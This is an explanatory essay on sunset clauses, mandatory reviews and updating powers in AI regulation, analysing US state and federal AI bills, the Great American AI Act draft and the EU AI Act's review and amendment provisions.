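# Sunset clauses and mandatory review provisions in AI regulation

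## Expiry dates, review duties and updating powers

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A mandatory review clause leaves the law in force but requires a named body to evaluate it by a set date. Legislatures have long used both in fields where they expected the facts or the technology to change. Lawmakers in several US states, in Congress and in the European Union have now written or proposed AI rules that expire, that take effect after a delay, or that an official must re-examine or may update. All of these provisions create an opportunity to reconsider the law, but they differ in what happens to it if nobody does.

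### What happens if nobody acts

| Device | What it provides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law, or part of it, ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it | The law lapses |
| Review clause | A named body must evaluate the law by a set date | The law continues, whatever the review finds and even if no review takes place |
| Updating power | An executive body may change specified parts of the law, such as a list or a threshold, without a new statute | The list or threshold stays as it was |
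| Delayed effect | The legislature passes the law now, but its duties begin on a later date | The duties begin on that date |
| Sunrise clause | The law takes effect only once a condition holds, such as the regulator being ready to enforce it | The law never takes effect |

Neither delayed effect nor a sunrise clause imposes duties on the day a law passes. Under delayed effect, the duties start automatically on a set date, and opponents need another vote to postpone them again. A sunrise clause puts the burden on those who want the duties to start. The legal scholar Ranchordás (2015), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, defines it as a provision that comes into force only after a given date and only once someone has verified specific conditions. She recommends it for technologies, such as driverless cars, that are too immature for a regulator to know what to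 require. However, a regulator who never gets ready can keep the law from applying.

Modern sunset laws began in Colorado in 1976, when the state gave its regulatory agencies staggered expiry dates. Each agency would cease to exist unless new legislation renewed it, as Woodard and Howe explain in *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (1989). Thirty-five states had such laws by 1982, according to *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), a survey for Common Cause, an advocacy group that had campaigned for them.

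Colorado's current procedure, described in *The Sunset Process* (Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, 2026), combines a review with an expiry date. A state research office must report on each agency by October 15 of the year before the agency is due to end, and a legislative committee then holds a public hearing. The legislature can vote to continue the agency for up to 15 years, which is generally called reauthorization. If it passes nothing, the agency has one more year to wind up its affairs.

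A sunset clause can apply to an updating power alone. For example, a law might have no expiry date but let an executive body amend its list of regulated uses for only five years. If no vote renews that power, it ends when the five years are up, while the rest of the law stays in force. This meets the definition of a sunset clause because part of the law has expired on a set date without a vote to renew it.

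Companies under that law keep the duties set out in the last version of the list, whereas an ordinary sunset would end them, and only the legislature can now change those duties. If the power instead renews automatically unless legislators object, the provision is not a sunset clause, even though it contains a date. Classifying the EU AI Act's time-limited delegation of power to the European Commission therefore requires asking which part of the law expires and what happens if legislators do not object.

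### Deciding in stages

Expiring laws are much older than the word "sunset". *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) traces them through the colonial assemblies and the founding of the United States. The Constitution limits military appropriations to two years, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because Congress would have to debate the need for an army, and vote on it in front of its constituents, at least every two years. Thomas Jefferson went further and held that every law naturally expires after 19 years. James Madison replied that bargaining and lobbying around each expiry would bring instability and faction.

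Gersen starts from the premise that temporary and permanent laws differ in form only in their default, since a legislature can extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one. The default matters because legislating takes resources. Enactment costs are the effort of getting a bill past committees, both chambers and the executive. Maintenance costs are the resources supporters and opponents use between votes to defend the law or try to undo it. A temporary law probably takes less effort to pass the first time. It also has lower maintenance costs when expiry is near, because opponents would rather wait than fight for early repeal. Extending the law then incurs enactment costs again.

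In Gersen's analysis, a sunset clause can raise or lower the total effort of legislating, but it clearly shifts more of that effort onto a policy's supporters in the sunset year. They must then win a vote to keep the policy, whereas under a permanent law they need only block a vote to repeal it, which he calls "almost certainly easier".

According to Gersen, the public mostly gets information in return. He describes temporary law as "staged decisionmaking", in which the legislature decides once under uncertainty and again some years later, when it knows at least as much as before and usually more. If the facts determine the right answer to a policy question, the later decision should correct some of the errors in the earlier one. Time also lets alarm subside. People overestimate dangers that come vividly to mind, and legislators respond to them, but an expiry date limits how long a biased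 decision stays in force. Lobbyists also have a reason not to mislead legislators at the start, because they know they will need the same legislators at renewal. Gersen compares temporary law with venture capital, where investors pay out money in rounds and can stop between them.

He warns that better information later may not help much if legislators give a bill little thought because it is temporary. Where the original decision was probably right, a sunset clause yields little knowledge, requires a second round of enactment and gives opponents a chance to end a good law. He therefore favors temporary laws where uncertainty is high, especially for newly recognized risks, and uses the US response to terrorism as his case study. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has since proposed expiry dates for AI laws.

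Letting a law lapse can provide evidence of whether it was needed. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2014), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, imagine a city where 95 percent of restaurants allow smoking. A two-year ban cuts the share to zero and then expires. If the share returns to 95 percent, the market had been giving people what they wanted and the ban was solving no problem. If it rises only to 10 percent, the old pattern persisted out of habit, and the new one will last without enforcement.

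A sunset clause can test whether a law is still needed, but only if the legislature actually lets the law expire and the behavior it regulates shows up quickly and often. If a rule is meant to prevent a rare disaster, a year without one after expiry would show little about whether the rule was needed.

### Who gathers the evidence

An expiry date creates an occasion for a better decision but does not supply the evidence for it. Work on adaptive regulation, meaning rules designed from the start to be revised as evidence comes in, addresses this gap. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) reserve the term "planned adaptation" for programs that commit in advance to re-evaluating an existing policy from scratch and make a systematic effort to collect new facts for that re-evaluation.

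They then looked for examples among 32 US federal initiatives to revisit existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. More than half were ruled out immediately, because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they affected only minor requirements. Some of the rest were cases of "changing without learning", in which agencies altered or dropped rules without a concerted attempt to find out what the rules had done. Others were "learning without changing". The federal highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had been adjusted as a result. Five programs remained, covering air-quality standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

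The air-quality program is the most complete of the five. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. Research staff summarize the science and outside specialists vet the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the standard. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for research aimed at the coming reviews. The standard moved from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometers, and later to those under 2.5, as studies tied the smaller particles most strongly to illness.

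The agency nonetheless missed its five-year deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. The old standard stayed in force when a review was late, so no one lost existing protection. But the deadline put pressure on the agency only because outsiders could sue to enforce it.

McCray and colleagues draw two lessons for the design of any review clause. First, in all five programs, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. Second, scheduling a rule's reopening creates demand for research, because few funders will pay to study a question that the government treats as closed. Both lessons can be applied without an expiry date, since none of the five programs depends on the threat of one.

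Their survey also gives reason for caution about updating powers. No agency had enthusiastically promoted self-correction, and any planned adaptation had come from outside the agency. Officials cited thin budgets, and the researchers add that agencies may fear that reversing themselves would look weak. The idea of planned adaptation has since spread to newer technologies. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the report of a 2016 International Risk Governance Council conference, applies it to autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

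Experimental legislation requires even more rigor. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, distinguishes it from a sunset clause, which only sets the date a law expires. An experimental rule is temporary, applies to a limited area or group, and exists to test a legal solution. Her example is a trial that lets drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 kilometers an hour on selected highways at weekends. Officials then compare traffic flow and air quality on those highways with conditions on roads under the ordinary limit.

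Ranchordás writes that the legal basis for such a trial should state its objectives, duration and evaluation criteria. If the criteria are not fixed beforehand, people who have already taken sides can choose whichever measure suits them. Trials often fall short in practice, and she lists poor evaluations, politicization and early termination among the problems. She also warns that a badly designed experiment makes a political choice look more objective than it is.

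A law with an ordinary sunset clause can also be hard to evaluate. If it binds every company in a state from the same day, there is no untreated group for comparison, so even an honest evaluator may struggle to tell what the law did. Writing evaluation criteria into the law is not enough either. Stephens found such criteria in every state sunset law, yet almost half of the states named the lack of usable measures of agency performance as a major problem.

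### The case for lasting laws

In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) rejects the claim that expiry dates give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. She calls laws without an expiry date "lasting" rather than "permanent" because Congress can amend or repeal them when the facts change. Her example is the US travel ban on foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and lifted in 2008 after scientific opinion had shifted. The example shows that Congress can correct a lasting law, but it was slow to do so here, taking fifteen years.

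Her more damaging point is that legislators may ignore new evidence and vote as they had always meant to, or as organized interests press them to. Repeated contact with lobbyists, which Gersen sees as encouraging honesty, can just as well draw legislators closer to the lobby. Congress has, for example, repeatedly renewed a group of temporary tax breaks since the 1970s, including the credit for research spending, which it extended for about thirty years, typically one year at a time. Only five of 21 such provisions due to expire in 2008 did so.

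States have had mixed results with sunset laws. Kysar notes that states eventually abandoned most of their broad sunset laws, after costly reviews of doubtful use. Colorado's early reviews cost $212,000, and closing three small agencies saved $6,810. Stephens reported better results. Of the nearly 1,500 agencies that states had reviewed since 1976, almost one in five had ended and one in three had changed.

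Those terminations make the process look somewhat more effective than it was. Mississippi scheduled sixteen agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was functioning. Alabama's lower house voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours. Still, modifying a third of agencies is a real effect, and it suggests that the reviews did more good by repairing agencies than by closing them.

Kysar adds that a sunset clause can distort the evidence it is supposed to produce. Taxpayers rush to use a tax cut before it lapses, so their response overstates the effect of a lasting cut. Firms facing a costly environmental rule may hold back on compliance if they expect the rule to disappear. Legislators also can't easily pick the right expiry date. Ideally a law would expire when it begins to do more harm than good, but if legislators could foresee that moment, they would have little need to review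 the law later.

She also disputes the argument that fear leads to too much regulation of new risks. People discount future losses, cling to the status quo and dismiss evidence against their views, all of which can lead to too little regulation.

She recommends a presumption against temporary law, which is strongest where legislators use expiry dates to make tax cuts look cheaper and weaker for emergencies and experiments. Her position is therefore closer to Gersen's than the titles of their papers suggest. They still disagree about how legislatures behave when a law is about to expire, and a small calculation shows how much that matters.

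### An illustration with numbers

The figures here are invented. A new rule has a 0.6 chance of being good and worth +10 a year, and a 0.4 chance of being bad and worth -10 a year. Its average value is +2 a year, so it is worth passing. After three years everyone knows which kind of rule it is, and seven years remain. Let r be the chance that the legislature renews a good rule that is about to expire, and q the chance that it repeals a bad permanent one. Assume that it never renews a bad rule and never repeals a good one.

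The first three years are the same under either design. Over the remaining seven, a good law is worth 70 and a bad law is worth -70.

- With a sunset clause, only a renewed good law contributes anything: 0.6 × 70 × r = 42r.
- Without one, a good law always survives and a bad law survives unless the legislature repeals it: 42 - 28(1 - q).

If renewal and repeal are equally likely (r = q = 0.5), permanence scores higher than the sunset clause, 28 to 21. If good laws are nearly always renewed and bad ones are seldom repealed (for example, r = 0.9 and q = 0.3), the sunset clause scores higher, 37.8 to 22.4.

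A sunset clause can end good laws, with an expected loss of 42(1 - r), while permanence can keep bad ones, with an expected loss of 28(1 - q). The sunset clause is better only when its expected loss is smaller, which requires 1 - r to be less than two-thirds of 1 - q. More generally, if legislators expect a law to do more good than harm, a sunset clause is better only if r exceeds q, meaning that a good law is more likely to be renewed than a bad one is to be repealed.

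Renewal is not obviously easier than repeal, since both require a new statute that must clear the same committees and chambers. The difference may be the deadline, which forces a renewal bill onto the agenda, whereas legislators can put off a repeal bill indefinitely.

The tax breaks Kysar describes suggest that legislatures also renew bad laws, which is a different problem. If a legislature renews a good law with probability r and a bad one with probability s, the sunset clause is worth 42r - 28s. If renewal is a formality, with r and s both at 0.9, the clause is worth 12.6, compared with 14 for a permanent law that is never repealed.

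The same arithmetic applies to a review clause. If an evaluation makes the repeal of a bad law more likely, it raises q, and each increase of 0.1 in q adds 2.8 to the value of the permanent law without putting a good law at risk.

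## American AI laws and bills that expire or are postponed

### A one-line extension in Utah

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (SB 149) took effect on May 1, 2024, with a repeal date of May 1, 2025. Under the act, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must say so to anyone who asks, and members of licensed professions such as medicine must say so unprompted. The act also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a "learning laboratory" where companies can get temporary relief from state rules, such as reduced fines, while they test a product. The office studies the results and recommends legislation.

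The repeal date applied only to the chapter of the state code that establishes the office and the laboratory. The 2024 act put its disclosure rules in another chapter, so they would have stayed in force if legislators had let the date pass, but the state would have lost the office and laboratory it uses to learn about AI.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), known as SB 332, extends the state's AI chapter by moving its repeal date to July 1, 2027, and changes nothing else. The bill contains no findings about the chapter's first year and requires no evaluation before the new date. The repeal date appears in a list of similar dates, including those for two advisory boards on vehicle franchises. Expiry dates are routine in Utah, and legislators can extend one without reviewing the policy.

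To renew the act without a gap, supporters of SB 332 needed the approval of two-thirds of the members of each house. With only an ordinary majority, the bill would have taken effect on May 7, 2025, six days after the act's repeal.

Legislators made their substantive changes in separate bills that year. SB 226 narrowed the disclosure rules, and HB 452 regulated mental-health chatbots, which the office had already studied. The office's work contributed to legislation, but a permanent office with a duty to report could have done the same.

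### New York's bargain

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law on state agencies' use of AI in December 2024. Its worker protections, which restrict the state from replacing employees with AI, expire in July 2028. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024), the expiry date was part of a last-minute deal to get the law signed. The deal also freed agencies from having to test AI systems for risks to civil liberties before using them.

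As Gersen would predict, the expiry date helped the worker protections become law, but keeping them after 2028 will take another vote and a governor's signature. A date set by bargaining may not match when useful evidence becomes available. The deal also removed tests that would have helped legislators learn more about how agencies' systems affect people.

### Postponement in Colorado

Colorado passed its AI Act (SB 24-205) in 2024 without an expiry date. The act requires developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing to take care to prevent discrimination. It also requires impact assessments and lets consumers appeal decisions. These duties were to begin on February 1, 2026.

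Industry groups objected from the start, and the governor, the attorney general and others called for revisions soon after enactment. A state task force reported in February 2025 that the two sides agreed on some changes but remained firmly opposed on others. Legislators could not settle the matter in their regular session, so they postponed the duties to June 30, 2026, in a special session that August.

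In March 2026 a working group convened by Governor Jared Polis proposed replacing the law. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Eying Possible Do-Over of Landmark AI Law* (2026), the proposal would drop the general duty of care and most of the obligations on companies that use AI systems. Developers would have to document what their systems can do, and companies would have to notify consumers after an adverse decision. The legislative session ran until mid-May, and the original duties would begin on June 30 unless a new statute passed.

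By then Colorado had debated the act for nearly two years without putting it into practice. No company had been required to complete an impact assessment under it, and no consumer had been able to use its right of appeal. Legislators had to rely on forecasts of compliance costs, many of them from the companies that would pay those costs.

An expiring law is in force while the legislature waits, so it can produce compliance records, complaints and court cases, which a postponed law does not. Legislators can use a postponement to negotiate better wording or to watch places that regulate first, although the EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk AI. Postponement also spares companies the expense of complying with rules that may soon change, but it leaves the people the law was meant to protect without that protection in the meantime.

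PYMNTS suggests that Colorado's working group proposed a lighter law partly to reduce the risk of a federal override. The White House wanted Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, and an executive order threatened some of those states' federal broadband money. A delay gives legislators time to respond to such political pressure as well as to evidence.

### Time limits on preemption

A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same matter. A sunset clause in a preemption law works differently from one in a regulation, because it ends a ban on state regulation. If Congress does nothing, states regain their power to regulate.

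In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Two senators briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but the deal collapsed, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. The ban would not have placed any federal duties on AI developers.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the White House, offered a narrower bargain later that year. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, drafted a federal statute with a three-year "learning period". During those years, states could not impose new duties on how developers build and release models in four areas:

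- algorithmic pricing
- algorithmic discrimination
- disclosure mandates
- mental health

They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI.

In exchange, developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years would publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers of popular products that children might use would publish the rules that govern their models' behavior. The preemption section expires, but the transparency section has no end date of its own. Unless Congress acted, developers would still have their federal duties after three years, and states could add more.

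The preemption section does not require anyone to study what happens during the learning period. The published plans and lawsuits would provide some evidence, and Ball considers lawsuits better suited than fixed regulations to a fast-changing technology. But the ban would stop states from trying different rules for developers in the four areas, removing a useful source of comparison. Congress would learn how AI developed without such rules, but very little about what effects the rules would have had.

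There is also a risk that a temporary ban becomes permanent, as happened with the Internet Tax Freedom Act's limits on state taxes.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a much longer proposal in June 2026, a discussion draft titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It sets expiry dates for federal duties as well as for preemption.

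Its main duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The draft's main provisions end as follows, counting from enactment:

| Provision | What it does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Bars states from specifically regulating the development of AI models | 3 years |
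| Developers' duties | Require safety frameworks, reports on new models and reports of serious incidents | 3 years |
| Audits | Require large frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors | 3 years |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models and licenses the auditors | 3 years |
| Support for open-source software | Gives maintainers security grants and access to advanced models | 3 years |
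| AI testbeds | Let government and companies test AI systems together | 7 years |
| Sharing of cyber threat information | Extends legal protection for companies that share it | 2035 |
| Whistleblower protection | Bars retaliation against workers who report AI-related violations of federal law | No end date |

These periods all run from enactment. Preemption would start immediately, but large frontier developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. During that year, a state could not enforce its own framework requirement, and the federal one might not yet apply. The framework and auditor duties might therefore bind companies for only 24 of the 36 months that preemption would last.

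The delay also limits what Congress could learn before it had to decide on renewal. The center's director must report to Congress by January 1 of each year, starting in 2028, on safety incidents, audit results and any gaps in the center's powers. If the draft became law on January 1, 2027, the first report would be due on the same day as the first frameworks, so it would contain little or nothing from the audits. The second, in January 2029, could draw on about a year of audits. The third would be due on January 1, 2030, the day the law expired.

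Congress would therefore have one well-informed annual report to base its decision on, and any audit summaries the center published in between. Enactment in July 2027 would work better, because the January 2030 report would arrive six months before expiry with about 18 months of evidence.

The director must also recommend updates to the definitions of the companies and models covered, much as California requires each year for its own law. The director cannot make those changes. The Secretary of Commerce could write detailed regulations on developers' duties, but a separate clause ends that authority after three years. If Congress renewed the duties but overlooked this clause, the regulations would still bind companies, but the Secretary could make only minor corrections to them.

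The draft's testbed program is better designed for learning than its preemption section, which does not require any evaluation. Officials must develop measures of the program's success and evaluate it within three years of setting it up, which leaves Congress at least three more years before the program ends. However, the officials who run the program also evaluate it, which is a weakness because McCray and colleagues found that successful programs kept assessment and decision-making separate.

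### The day after expiry

If Congress passed the draft and then did nothing more, the federal duties and the ban on state rules would end together.

States could again regulate how companies develop models once the draft's preemption ended. The draft blocks state laws without repealing them, so under the usual understanding of preemption, any law still on the books would become enforceable again. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that national standards would replace them. It also lists a California law on training data, and part of another on watermarking, as preempted.

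In practice the two labels mean the same thing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the bill does not distinguish between them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the preemption clause could cover all three frontier laws.

States without such laws would probably have to wait until the ban ended to begin legislating. The draft forbids them to "establish" a law on model development during the three years, which arguably rules out even passing one that would start later.

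Once these sections expire, federal law would no longer require developers to publish frameworks, report incidents or submit to audits. State attorneys general would lose the power to enforce those duties, which comes from the same sections. The Commerce Department could presumably keep a testing center as an ordinary office, as it does now, but the center could no longer license auditors. Penalties for earlier violations would survive, because a general federal statute preserves them when a temporary law expires, unless that law provides otherwise.

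Whistleblower protection would remain but cover less, because it applies only to reports of violations of federal law, and the main federal duties would have expired. It would not protect workers who reported violations of the revived state laws. Developers must keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but the section that imposes this duty expires after three.

The draft would not preempt state powers over the use and deployment of AI. It would also leave in place state laws that apply generally, such as those on civil rights, and common law claims.

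Congress could also renew some sections and not others, since each has its own sunset clause. If it renewed only preemption, neither the federal duties nor state rules would govern how companies develop models. If it renewed only the duties, developers would face both federal and state rules. The shared deadline gives both sides something to lose, which may encourage them to renew the whole package. But a group that prefers expiry to renewal of the package has a reason to block the vote.

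### Whether the regime would unwind

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly welcomed the draft but objected that most of its complex system of testing, licensing and audits would wind down after three years unless Congress acted. Cato said this would expose the system to "volatile political winds" and that any progress could be lost.

Cato objects to letting the rules expire because it thinks companies might then face more improvised government intervention, which clear, stable rules could replace. It sees an example in June 2026, when the government barred foreign nationals from using two new models made by the AI company Anthropic, which responded by suspending access for all customers.

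The prospect of expiry could also weaken the system before the three years are up. An auditing firm would have to develop its methods and obtain a license for a market that might last only two years. The center would have to recruit scarce technical experts while scheduled to close. Developers might also do only the minimum, which Kysar warns firms may do when they expect a costly rule to disappear.

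The sponsors do not appear to have answered Cato directly, but they had already defended part of the design. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said the end of preemption would force Congress "to remain engaged" as case law and technology changed. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, made a similar point in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

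This is a reasonable case for limiting preemption, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to revisit a ban that suited the industry. But it is not a reason to end the audits and the testing center on the same day. Ball's draft shows that Congress could end preemption on a set date and keep the federal duties.

The law on sharing cyber threat information shows that a dispute about something else can hold up the renewal of a technology law. It was due to expire at the end of September 2026, and the draft would extend it to 2035. Roll Call reported that a long-term renewal had stalled, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

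Some critics thought even three years of preemption was too long. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake" because states could not respond to new harms from a fast-moving technology. A sunset clause limits how long states are blocked from responding, but it doesn't help people who are harmed before the preemption ends.

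On July 23, 2026, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from the June draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) identifies it as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and lists Trahan among its original cosponsors. The bill would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The three-year limits discussed above are from the June draft.

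Senators were negotiating a separate bill by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for a duty of care on developers, a federal power to block the release of unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by September 14, so any sunset clause could not be compared with the one in the House draft. An expiry date would matter more in the Senate bill, because a lapse would also end the government's power to block a release.

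## Review and updating under the EU AI Act and in compute thresholds

The EU AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, has no expiry date. It requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to carry out reviews on a set timetable and allows it to amend some parts of the Act. If nobody acts, companies' existing duties continue, including any based on outdated lists or figures.

### What the Commission must review and what it can change

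Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the list of AI practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as social scoring, and the list of uses that Annex III classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on, among other things, whether Annex III needs new subject areas and whether supervision could work better. It must review the whole Act by August 2, 2029, and then every four years. By August 2, 2031, it must also assess the Act's enforcement and, where appropriate, propose changes.

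In July 2026, the EU amended many parts of the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows no changes to Article 112.

The Commission can make some changes by delegated act, a measure that amends details of an EU law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by three more months. Other changes need new legislation, which both must pass.

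| Part of the Act | How it can change | When the Commission must review it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | New legislation | Every year |
| High-risk uses within the eight areas of Annex III | Delegated act | Every year |
| The eight areas themselves | New legislation | By August 2, 2028, then every four years |
| Compute threshold for general-purpose models (Article 51) | Delegated act | No date of its own, but the whole Act is due for review by August 2, 2029, then every four years |

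Article 7 limits the Commission's power to amend Annex III. The Commission may add a use only if it belongs to one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission could therefore add a new kind of hiring software, but it could not add a field that the annex leaves out.

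Under Article 97, these updating powers last five years from August 1, 2024. The Commission must report on them at least nine months before they end, by about the end of October 2028. The powers then renew for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Because they renew by default, this is not a sunset clause. Either institution can also revoke the powers at any time, but delegated acts already in force would remain so.

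An objection that blocked the delegation's renewal would also end the Commission's yearly duty to check the prohibited practices, because Article 112 requires the yearly review only until the delegation ends. The duty would end even though the Commission never had the power to change the list of prohibited practices.

### The first yearly review

The Commission adopted its first yearly review on May 20, 2026. It had missed the original deadline in August 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026, COM(2026) 234), draws on meetings with member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

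The consultation received 547 responses. Just over 10 percent of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and around 20 percent wanted changes to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the current lists, so the figures probably overstate support for keeping them unchanged.

The incidents came from an OECD monitor that uses AI to collect reports, mostly from the news. The Commission sorted all 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about a tenth involved products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, which the Act covers separately. Others concerned unlabeled deepfakes or harms that had not happened.

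That left about 30 percent, or roughly 1,100 incidents, for closer examination. About two-thirds of these related to the prohibitions and the rest to the high-risk areas. The summaries were often too short for officials to tell whether the Act covered an incident, and the Commission gave only rough proportions.

The Commission identified one potential gap in the prohibitions, which concerned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Article 5 already banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. But the Commission concluded that the bans did not apply, because these systems do not manipulate victims into harmful behavior.

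It proposed no additions to Annex III, though it marked several uses for further monitoring:

- chatbots offering mental health support
- AI used in debt collection
- political disinformation, which falls within an existing area of the annex but is not clearly among the listed uses
- tenant screening and insurance other than life and health cover

Throughout the review, the Commission and the member states said it was too early to judge. The prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, authorities could not enforce them until August 2026, and the high-risk duties had not started. Nine member states wrote that they saw no need to change the prohibitions, and seven said the same of the high-risk list.

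This was a fair description of mid-2025, when the Commission gathered its evidence, but that evidence was at least ten months old at publication. The Commission wrote that a more substantive evaluation of Article 5 would become possible once the prohibitions had applied for at least a year, but they had already applied for more than fifteen months when it published.

The yearly schedule also began before there was much to review, but an early review can identify practices the law doesn't cover, as this one did.

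### The ban came before the review

The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which banned the systems that the Commission had identified, seven weeks after the review appeared. The dates of the negotiations show that the review did not prompt the ban.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on November 19, 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. The proposal contained no such ban, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. The Commission already had the incident data and consultation responses it would later use in the review.

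Around New Year, users of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's platform X, generated thousands of sexualized images, many of women or minors. On January 15, according to MLex, 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on AI nudity apps. The following week, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Parliament that the Commission was considering one, according to European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*.

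The Council added a ban to its negotiating position on March 13, and on March 26 Parliament adopted a position that also included one. The two institutions reached a provisional agreement on May 7, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). The Commission adopted its review on May 20. Parliament approved the final text on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

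The published review therefore cannot have prompted the ban. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links the ban to the Grok scandal, which fits the dates much better. Commission officials may have shared their findings privately during the negotiations, but those findings had not led the Commission to propose a ban itself.

The review duty may have helped in a smaller way. The preamble to the Omnibus cites Article 112's requirement to keep Article 5 under review before explaining why an amendment was needed, but it does not mention the Commission's findings.

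Lawmakers moved quickly partly because a bill to amend the Act was already under negotiation. Otherwise, the Commission would have had to draft a separate proposal and take it through both institutions. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers systems built to produce this material, as well as those that can foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards.

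### Postponed duties, unchanged review dates

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for uses listed in Annex III moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and legislators concluded that keeping the original dates would raise compliance costs too much.

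The Commission had proposed something closer to a sunrise clause for the Annex III duties. The duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability. The final law has them. Companies now know when they must comply, but the standards may be late again.

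Legislators postponed the high-risk duties but not the reviews. Until the duties for Annex III uses begin in December 2027, the yearly reviews will have no direct evidence of how the high-risk duties work, and the Commission can again reasonably say that it is too early to judge. The evaluation due by August 2, 2028, can be based on at most eight months of experience with Annex III uses, and the duties for regulated products begin only that day. The 2029 review of the whole Act will be the first based on more than a year of experience.

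### Who can update a compute threshold

The Commission can change the compute threshold much more easily than the list of prohibited practices. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", such as testing them for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that trigger these duties if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

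Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but sets no date for checking whether a change is necessary. The yearly review does not cover the threshold, so the only scheduled chance to examine it is the review of the whole Act.

The EU compute threshold creates only a presumption, so a somewhat outdated figure does not make every classification wrong. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does.

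California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety, uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover it.

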